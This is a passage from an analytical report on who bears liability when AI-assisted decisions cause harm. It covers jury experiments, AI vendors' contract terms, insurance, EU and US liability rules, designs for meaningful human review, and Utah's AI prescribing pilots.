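The second study also compared a machine that drove alone with one that a human was supposed to monitor. Both made the same mistake, but the blame score for the machine or its maker was 75.6 when the machine drove alone and 59.5 with a human monitor. Adding the monitor therefore gave people someone else to blame and also reduced the blame on the machine or its maker.

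The gap in blame between human and machine was statistically significant in all five studies, but it was only 2.6 points in the representative sample. That is weak support for Awad and colleagues' prediction that juries will be too lenient towards carmakers when both the driver and the car have erred. In the Benavides case, the jury assigned most of the fault to the driver but still ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million.

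Results also reversed when only one party was at fault. If a machine overrode a human's correct decision and killed someone, participants blamed the machine far more than the human, just as they blamed a human who wrongly overrode a machine. In 2022, Peng Liu and Yong Du reported a stronger reversal, in which people blamed automation and the companies behind it more than they blamed a human driver who had caused the same kind of crash. People seem most likely to spare machines when a human could also have prevented the harm, but the evidence doesn't support a general rule that they do so.

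### Mock juries and radiologists

Jurors decide legal fault as well as blame, and an AI's correct warning can make a reviewer's mistake look worse to them. Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave 1,334 American adults a hypothetical lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The versions differed in whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the abnormality.

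AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by a company that sells radiology AI, reports that 72.9% of mock jurors sided against a radiologist who missed a brain bleed the AI had flagged. The share was about 56% when there was no AI and 50% when the AI also missed the bleed. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein warns that missing something the AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI.

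Such verdicts would push radiologists to accept the AI's flags, including the false ones. In every version of the experiment, the radiologist had missed a real abnormality, so the experiment didn't test how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false alarm and put a patient through needless surgery. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that giving jurors the AI's error rates made them less severe toward the radiologist. A radiologist's lawyer would therefore want to show the jury how often the AI raises false alarms.

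The same team then varied how the radiologist worked. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged a case in which an AI had correctly flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist had dismissed it. Some were told that the radiologist had looked at the scan only after the AI flagged it. The rest were told that she had examined it once without the AI and again after seeing its result. Reading the scan twice reduced the share of participants siding with the patient by 22 percentage points. In an interview with AJMC (2026), Bernstein described this as a trade-off, because reading every scan twice takes longer.

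The patient suffered the same injury in both versions, but jurors gave the radiologist credit for an extra step that had not helped. That credit protected the radiologist much as a liability shield would. Independent first readings may well catch more bleeds, but hospitals could adopt them for legal protection even if they caught no more.

An earlier experiment by Kevin Tobia and colleagues suggests that following AI advice can also protect a doctor. They asked 2,000 American adults about a patient harmed by a doctor's choice of treatment. When the AI had recommended standard care, participants were less inclined to hold the doctor liable if she had accepted the advice than if she had rejected it. Rejecting a recommendation for unusual treatment gave no similar protection. Both findings would make reviewers more reluctant to overrule a machine, which oversight laws are meant to let them do.

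### How contracts move the cost

After a verdict or settlement determines who pays the victim, contracts often determine whether that party can recover the money from someone else. AI companies' standard terms generally make the customer responsible for checking output. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use require users to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing it. Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms likewise leave customers to decide whether output suits their purposes and where a person should review it. A user who skips the check has broken the contract, which weakens any claim against the AI company.

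These terms don't bind a rejected job applicant or an injured patient who never agreed to them, so a victim may still sue the maker if the law allows it. The terms mainly limit what the user can recover from the maker afterwards, which business contracts for AI commonly cap at about a year's fees.

A cap on the maker's liability can remove its incentive to choose a better design. In the running example, amounts are in thousands of dollars per 1,000 decisions. Suppose nobody reviews the decisions, buyers cannot see quality, and the user can recover from the maker whatever it pays to victims. Without a cap, the basic design costs the maker 200 in damages, while the better design costs it 110, including 60 for the design itself. With any cap below 110, the basic design is cheaper for the maker. The maker then chooses the basic design, and the user pays the damages above the cap.

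Some indemnities shift costs back to AI makers. Microsoft, for example, promises to cover customers sued for copyright infringement, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic offer business customers similar protection. These promises usually have conditions. OpenAI's has excluded customers who ignored its safety features or should have known that the output was infringing. Nor do the promises normally cover someone whom a bank wrongly refused a loan. Makers have accepted liability for a risk they can reduce through their choice of training data and filters, but left users responsible for most errors in individual decisions.

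### Insurance

Insurance spreads the cost further, but American insurers have begun to exclude some AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced exclusions for harm arising from generative AI. Insurers can choose to add them to general liability policies, which cover injuries, property damage and some harms from advertising. Claims over a wrongful rejection or bad professional advice usually fall under other policies, some of which have their own AI exclusions.

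Bauer argues that losing insurance also makes it harder for firms to show that their human oversight is real. A firm can offer to pay clients if its reviewers fail, and the offer is more convincing from a firm with capable reviewers. But clients will believe it only up to the amount the firm could pay, which without insurance is limited to its own capital. Bauer adds that clients learn nothing about a firm's reviewers from its insurance, however large the policy, if the insurer doesn't monitor the firm. The argument comes from a model, not from evidence about how clients behave.

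In principle, insurers could charge lower premiums for careful human review. In the running example's basic design, careful review reduces expected claims from 200 to 80. An insurer that could verify careful review could therefore cut the premium by up to 120, and the user would spend 50 on it to get the discount. If the insurer can verify only that someone recorded a review, the user will choose nominal review, which reduces expected claims by only 20. If the premium doesn't depend on review at all, a fully insured user has no financial reason to do any.

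An insurer can also make human review a condition of cover and refuse to pay if the user skipped it. There appear to be no published figures on how common such conditions are or what discount they earn. Munich Re has sold specialist insurance for AI errors since 2018, and Armilla began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London in 2025. Both focus on whether the system performs as well as promised, which an insurer can test more easily than a reviewer's attention.

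Car insurance offers the clearest public price for the risk of a supervised AI system. In January 2026 the insurer Lemonade said it would charge Tesla owners about half as much per mile when Full Self-Driving was on. If the price reflects expected claims, Lemonade thinks a supervised system is much safer than a driver alone, though it may also be discounting to attract customers. These rates don't show how much the supervision contributes, because that would require a price for the same car driving itself without supervision.

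### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive gives victims a more direct claim against the manufacturer. It covers software, including AI, and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. Member states must apply it to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which is difficult when only the manufacturer understands the system.

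The directive eases that burden in several ways. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence once the victim has presented a plausible case. It must presume that the product was defective if:

- the maker fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
- the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and the court will presume it. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

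A reviewer's mistake does not reduce what the maker owes the victim. Under Article 13 of the directive, a maker remains fully liable when its defective product and a third party's act or omission together cause the damage. If a faulty diagnostic system misses a tumour and the doctor misses it too, the patient can claim the whole loss from the maker, which may then seek a contribution from the doctor or hospital. The maker can still argue that no one is entitled to expect a diagnostic aid to find every tumour, so the system was not defective.

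The directive's main limit is that it covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It doesn't compensate people simply for losing a job, a loan or a benefit, though most oversight laws target decisions about these. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have helped some of these people by making it easier to prove that a careless maker or user had caused their loss. Bauer notes that the Commission has proposed no successor. These people must rely on discrimination law, data protection law and each country's ordinary negligence rules.

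### American proposals

The United States has no comparable federal law, and the bills before Congress and in the states point in different directions.

| Proposal | Stage | Who would bear more of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill, 2025 | Makers, and users who modify or misuse a system |
| Trump America AI Act | Senate draft, March 2026 | Makers and users who fail to prevent foreseeable harm |
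| CLAIM Act | House draft, October 2026 | Makers |
| SAFE AI Act | House outline, November 2026 | Makers of the most advanced models |
| RISE Act | Senate bill, June 2025 | Professionals who use AI |
| Illinois SB 3444 | State bill, February 2026 | Victims of the largest harms |

The AI LEAD Act would change an ordinary user's position the most. A user could ask to be dismissed from a case if the maker is available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). If the maker is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the user may have to pay in its place. The bill would also cancel contract terms that unreasonably limit a maker's liability, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains. This would remove the kind of low liability cap that leads to the basic design in the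 running example. But a user who expects to be dismissed from the case has little financial reason to review anything.

The Trump America AI Act would place a duty of care on both makers and users, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm their AI agents cause, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026).

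The SAFE AI Act would mainly regulate safety. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, describes mandatory safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Civil penalties can deter developers, but they don't normally compensate victims. Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) that the draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. None of the federal proposals is law.

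The RISE Act would move more of the cost of harm onto the professionals who review AI output. It would shield developers from liability if they publish details of how they trained and specified their models, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). The shield covers AI used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, who would remain responsible for the advice they give. That comes close to making the user alone liable, which works badly when she can't judge the system's quality. Better disclosure would help her judge it, but only if a busy doctor can learn from it how often the system is wrong about her patients.

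The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect makers of advanced AI models from liability for "critical harms" they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published safety protocols. By contrast, the Future of Life Institute's model bill (2026) would not require victims of catastrophic harm to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control, so a maker couldn't escape liability by pointing to a human reviewer.

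### Whether compliance is a defence

Complying with an oversight mandate is usually helpful evidence but not a complete defence. The AI Act does not exempt makers or users who follow it from liability to victims. Under the Product Liability Directive, a maker can escape liability if a legal requirement caused the defect, but a duty to allow human oversight will rarely cause one. American courts generally treat compliance with a safety rule as a sign of reasonable care but let the jury decide that the defendant should have done more.

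One exception is that federal law blocks many state claims over medical devices approved through the Food and Drug Administration's strictest process, but most medical AI has reached the market by an easier route. Colorado's 2024 act would have created another by presuming that a firm that complied with it had used reasonable care, but the act was repealed.

Violating an oversight mandate can hurt a defendant more than complying helps. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, breaching a mandatory safety requirement can lead a court to presume that the product was defective. A maker that gave reviewers no workable way to override its system might face this presumption once the AI Act's oversight duties apply. In an American negligence case, a breach sometimes establishes carelessness by itself.

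Evidence of how someone did the review is likely to matter more than the fact that they did it. A hospital can use its logs to show that a radiologist examined a scan twice and recorded a reason for rejecting the AI's finding, and a patient's lawyer can use similar logs to show that a doctor signed a denial after 1.2 seconds.

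## Which oversight duties produce precaution

Courts examine how someone reviewed a decision only after it has caused harm, but lawmakers have to judge an oversight duty in advance. They can ask whether the reviewer has information the system lacks, time to use it, authority to act on it, and a reason to do so. They can also ask whether the maker still pays when an error harms someone.

A reviewer who lacks time, authority or a reason to look will catch very little, as Cigna's batch-signed claim denials showed. Giving the reviewer extra information matters slightly less, because a second reader of the same mammogram still finds some cancers that the first missed.

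The answers feed into a comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose nobody would review the decisions without the mandate, and expected harm would be H₀. Once the mandate is in force, the maker cuts its design spending by S, which raises the harm before review by D. Reviewers prevent a share m of that harm but cause harm F by overturning correct outputs, and review costs C. The mandate is worthwhile if

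m(H₀ + D) − F > C + (D − S).

The left side is the harm that review prevents minus the harm it causes. The right side is the cost of review plus the net loss from weaker design. This is the original test, H₀ − H₁ > C, with the maker's savings included.

In the running example, where amounts are in thousands of dollars per 1,000 decisions, suppose a duty of careful review leads the maker to replace the better design with the basic one. Review prevents 120 of harm and costs 50. The basic design adds 150 of harm and saves only 60, which brings the mandate's net cost to 140, so the mandate fails by 20. If the maker would have sold the basic design anyway, the mandate easily passes, because the 120 of prevented harm is weighed only against the 50 that review costs.

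When the user overrates the system, replacing nominal review with careful review cuts the total from 190 to 130, but the total is only 110 when the maker is liable. The mandate is therefore most useful where victims can't make the maker pay, for example because the maker is insolvent.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, also judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. In the most demanding form they describe, a person and an AI together do better than either alone. To justify a mandate, the pair only has to outperform the AI alone by more than the review costs.

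A draft law in Utah comes close to putting the five questions into a statute. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), the draft of 24 November requires a "meaningful review" of clinical AI to assess the specific output for the specific patient before it takes effect. Five practices don't count:

- spot checks that cover just some of the outputs;
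- checks made once the patient has already received the result;
- confirmation that the software worked or the paperwork is finished, and nothing more;
- a default under which the output takes effect if the clinician does nothing; and
- review by someone with too heavy a caseload, too little time or too little information.

The draft also leaves clinicians, hospitals and developers exposed to some liability. A clinician who relies on a wrong output is presumed to have acted properly only if nothing the system showed could reasonably have revealed the error, and this presumption doesn't protect the hospital or the developer. If a system acts before anyone reviews its output, patients can sue the developer for malpractice as if the developer were a doctor. This stops short of residual liability for the developer, because malpractice normally requires fault.

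### Planted errors

Firms seldom know what share of errors their reviewers catch, because nobody counts the ones they miss. Airports can measure this with threat image projection, software that since around 2000 has inserted pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' real bags. The software then tells the screener whether she caught the fake.

Experiments by Jeremy Wolfe of Harvard Medical School and his colleagues suggest why this is useful. In 2005 they reported that volunteers in a simplified baggage-screening task missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. They later found a similar effect in newly trained American airport screeners. In 2007 they reported that short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback were a partial remedy, helping people to keep finding rare targets afterwards without feedback.

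Results at real checkpoints are less encouraging. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover agents had carried fake weapons and explosives past American screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, after years of threat image projection. The agents were testing the whole checkpoint, including body searches, so their failure rate isn't the rate at which screeners miss items in X-rays. But it shows that good scores on planted images wouldn't prove that the whole process works. Security agencies keep most detection rates secret, so outsiders can't tell how much projection helps.

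The same method would be cheap for many desk-based decisions. In the running example, a firm could add 20 planted errors to every 1,000 decisions, using about $1,000 of careful reviewers' time. A careful reviewer would catch about 12 of them and a nominal reviewer about two. With a pass mark of seven, the firm would misjudge either kind of reviewer less than 1% of the time.

Planted errors can also give reviewers a reason to look that doesn't fade as the system improves. If a share t of cases contains a planted error, and missing one costs the reviewer s, checking is worth her while when

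m(eb + ts) > c.

A better system lowers e, the real error rate, but not t, the rate of planted errors. With 20 planted errors per 1,000 decisions, a reviewer who bears none of the real harm would check carefully only if each miss cost her about $4,200. Few employers could deduct that much from her pay, though the prospect of losing a licence might be enough. The incentive can also be too strong, because careful review of the better system costs more than it saves.

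The firm has to remove planted cases before they affect anyone, and it should vary them so that reviewers don't learn to recognise them. It should also plant correct outputs that look suspicious, because otherwise a reviewer could score perfectly by rejecting everything.

### Caseload limits and recorded reasons

European aviation rules normally limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray images, followed by at least 10 minutes away from them. Such limits are meant to prevent fatigue, but evidence from medicine gives them less clear support. Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reported in 2024 on 360 specialists who read more than a million women's mammograms in England. As a session went on, the specialists became faster and raised fewer false alarms, with no significant change in the share of cancers they found.

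A limit on the number of cases makes careful review possible. If a reviewer costs $60 an hour, the $50 careful review in the running example takes 50 minutes and the $10 nominal review takes ten. She can do about eight careful reviews in a seven-hour day. An inspector who finds 42 cases a day in the logs knows that she isn't reviewing carefully, without judging any of her decisions. Utah's phrase "too little time" would be easier to enforce with a limit like this for each type of decision. A limit can't make her use the time well, though, so it works best alongside planted errors.

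Requiring reasons can help or hurt, depending on whether reviewers who agree with the machine must also give them. If reviewers must explain only their disagreements, agreeing is easier. This probably influenced the participants who rejected fewer AI-extracted figures when they had to correct them, and it may have influenced Kentucky's judges too. A better rule would also require reasons for a random sample of agreements.

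A 2000 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues supports asking people to account for their accuracy in general. In a simulated flight task, students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors. Written reasons are weaker evidence of thought now than they were in 2000, because a language model can produce a plausible paragraph in seconds. An auditor could check whether a written reason cites a fact in the file that the machine's output left out.

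### A first judgment before the AI's answer

The most successful remedy Green and Chen tested was having people commit to an estimate before seeing the risk score. Zana Buçinca and colleagues similarly found in 2021 that forcing people to think before accepting an AI's advice reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, although people liked the most effective designs least.

In an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, published in 2022 by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, those who recorded a provisional reading first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Recording a judgment first therefore suits reviewers who know something the system doesn't. When the AI is much better than the reviewer, it may just lead her to reject more good advice.

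Having the reviewer do the whole task herself before checking the machine's version is also expensive. A firm could require this in only a random sample of cases and still learn how often people and the machine disagree when neither has influenced the other.

### Review aimed at uncertain cases

In the running example, directing reviewers to the cases most likely to be wrong saves the most money. Carefully reviewing that tenth of decisions cut the total cost from 110 to 85, assuming it contained all five of the better design's errors. If it contained only three, the total would be 97. Targeting is worthwhile as long as the reviewed tenth contains more than about 17% of the errors. The breast-screening trial MASAI is the best real-world evidence for targeting reviewers' attention.

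The danger is that the system will be confident when it is wrong. Reviewers who see only the cases it flags will never find those errors, so someone also has to check a random sample of the rest. A random tenth of the better design's decisions would contain half an error on average, so reviewing them carefully would cost 5 and prevent 3 of harm. That isn't worthwhile as precaution, but a smaller sample may be worth paying for to measure whether the flags still work.

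A legal duty to review every decision makes it harder for a firm to focus its reviewers on risky cases, since it must also pay for some review of the safe ones. A duty to monitor lets the firm put reviewers where they are most useful, but it also lets the firm use too few.

### Who should counter automation bias

The user controls most of these measures, yet the AI Act requires the maker to keep reviewers aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this division of duties doesn't match the causes of the bias. The bias occurs where people use the system, and research attributes it to motivation and working conditions as well as design. A maker that warns reviewers about the bias still can't reduce their caseload or discipline a manager who demands faster approvals.

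They also doubt that anyone could enforce the duty. To prove that a reviewer relied too much on a machine, a regulator needs to know the right answer, and many decisions don't have an agreed one. They ask whether the law should regulate the risk of bias directly instead of only requiring awareness of it. They propose that the technical standards supporting the Act refer to the latest research on how people work with AI.

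That proposal would keep the standards up to date, but a firm can't learn what to do from a reference to research. Dividing the duties by who controls each cause would be more useful. The maker should be responsible for the display, the warnings and the logs, and the user for caseloads, staffing and tests of whether overseers catch errors. Planted errors would solve part of the proof problem, because the firm knows the right answer to each one, but they wouldn't help with judgments such as whether an asylum seeker is credible.

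### Utah's prescribing pilot

Oversight can also change as evidence accumulates. On 5 October 2026, the start-up Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI prescribes only preapproved topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. Bruce (2026) reported the plan in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* for Becker's Hospital Review.

| Patients | What a physician does |
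|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews prescriptions after the AI has issued them |
| All later patients | Reviews a weekly sample |

Accounts of the middle stage differ slightly. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews covering 500 patients, while KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* says they cover roughly the next 500, which would end the stage near the 600th patient.

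Only the initial approvals can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient. Later reviews can correct a treatment or reveal a fault in the system, but under Utah's draft law they wouldn't count as meaningful review. Relying on later reviews is reasonable for acne creams, since a doctor can usually change a treatment that isn't working. It would be much riskier for a drug that can do permanent damage within a day.

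The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also forbids Nolla to use its patient terms to disclaim or limit its liability for harm from the AI's outputs. Because Nolla both makes and uses the system, this liability gives it a reason to improve the system even as its physicians check less.

### What evidence should govern each stage

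Reaching a fixed number of patients is a weak reason to relax oversight. If physicians find no serious errors among n patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That is 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. Physicians can therefore find common faults in the first stage, but they can't show that serious errors are rare.

Nolla says it tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand and that clinicians agreed with over 96% of the AI's recommendations. These figures are more informative than 100 patients alone, but they don't establish accuracy, because clinicians may accept a wrong recommendation if they see it before making up their own minds. The disagreements could also be trivial or dangerous. The state should want physicians' independent judgments on a sample of the same patients, and a rating of how much harm each disagreement could do, before it moves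 to review after the fact.

Utah's earlier pilot, in which an AI from the company Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, does some of this. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) explains that physicians initially approve every renewal, that reviewers rate disagreements by risk, and that Doctronic must show consistent safety before it can advance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly reports with separate agreement rates for renewals the AI accepted and those it denied. The distinction matters because wrongly approving a drug can injure a patient, while wrongly denying one can leave her untreated.

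Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* puts the thresholds at 250 reviewed renewals for each class of drug, followed by random checks of about 10%. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, after three months the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reported that the pilot was still in its first phase in November.

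Tanner also quotes Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, as saying nobody knows whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy is good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis. The right threshold depends on how often clinicians make the same mistakes and how much harm each mistake does, so no single figure could settle the question.

Before moving to a weekly sample, the state needs evidence that the sample is large enough to catch serious errors. Suppose a change to the system raises serious errors to 1% of prescriptions. A sample of 30 prescriptions has only a 26% chance of including one, and a 95% chance requires about 300. If physicians notice only 60% of the errors in the prescriptions they review, a 95% chance of catching one requires about 500, so the state also needs to know their detection rate. The pilot should return to an earlier stage after a serious error or a new version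 of the model.

### Green's institutional alternative

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the Doctronic pilot only after it had started, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*. In April the board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, saying the pilot was safe because a physician still reviewed every renewal. Green objects to using human review this way, to answer people who question whether an agency should use an algorithm at all.

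He proposes a two-step process he calls institutional oversight. An agency that wants to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions must first justify this in writing, with evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions and that the planned form of oversight works. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, suits the task badly or isn't trustworthy, the agency may not use it, even with a human reviewer. The agency must then publish the justification, and it can't start using the algorithm until the public has reviewed and approved that justification.

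This proposal is strong because it puts the burden of proof on the institution that wants the algorithm, much as European aviation rules put it on anyone who wants to remove a pilot. It also addresses faults that no reviewer of individual cases can fix. For example, the Australian agency behind Robodebt would have found the scheme much harder to start if it had been required to publish a legal and statistical case for averaging incomes.

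The main weakness of Green's process is that good evidence often doesn't exist until people have used the system. Agencies could run a limited trial with full human review, then seek approval for wider use. Public approval may also fail to stop harmful systems, because voters can favour a harsh system aimed at an unpopular group. Delay does harm when the algorithm would replace staff who make more mistakes. Green designed the process for governments, so a private employer or lender would need approval from a regulator instead of the public. Approval also doesn't settle who pays for later errors, so the maker's liability still matters.

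### Human review for reasons other than safety

Some supporters of human review would want it even if it prevented no accidents. Green describes the view that justice for individuals requires human judgment wherever a decision involves ethics or context. He also cites evidence that people find being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising, and the concern that automated decisions often give people no notice and no real chance to challenge them. On this view, someone who loses a benefit is entitled to make her case to a person who can respond to it, whatever the automated system's error rate.

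American law has long recognised a version of this right. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before cutting off their payments. A hearing can also correct errors, because the person affected often knows what the records leave out. Robodebt's victims, for example, knew when they had worked, which the averaging formula didn't take into account.

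Legitimacy is a more troublesome reason. In an experiment published in 1990, Allan Lind and colleagues let some people comment before a decision, some only afterwards, when their comments could not change it, and others not at all. People who commented beforehand rated the process fairest, but those who commented afterwards still rated it fairer than those who never commented. A powerless reviewer could therefore make a bad system feel fair, which is close to Green's concern that oversight makes flawed algorithms respectable.

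A mandate meant to give people a hearing needs different features from one meant to catch errors. The person affected must receive notice, the main reasons and the data used, early enough to reply before the decision does serious harm. Whoever hears the objection must be able to change the result and correct the record, and should have to answer each point in writing. When several people report the same fault, someone must have the power to suspend the system. A regulator would learn little about whether this was working from planted errors and override rates, and more from asking how many people knew they could object, how long they waited, and whether the answers addressed their objections.

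Such a right need not cost much if hearings are held only on request. In the running example, careful review of every decision under the better design costs $50,000. If 20 people asked for hearings at $200 each, the hearings would cost $4,000. If those 20 included two of the five people the system had wronged, and the hearings corrected 60% of those errors, they would prevent $12,000 in harm. A legislature might reasonably pay for hearings even if they corrected no errors, but it should then justify them as fair treatment, not as a safety measure.
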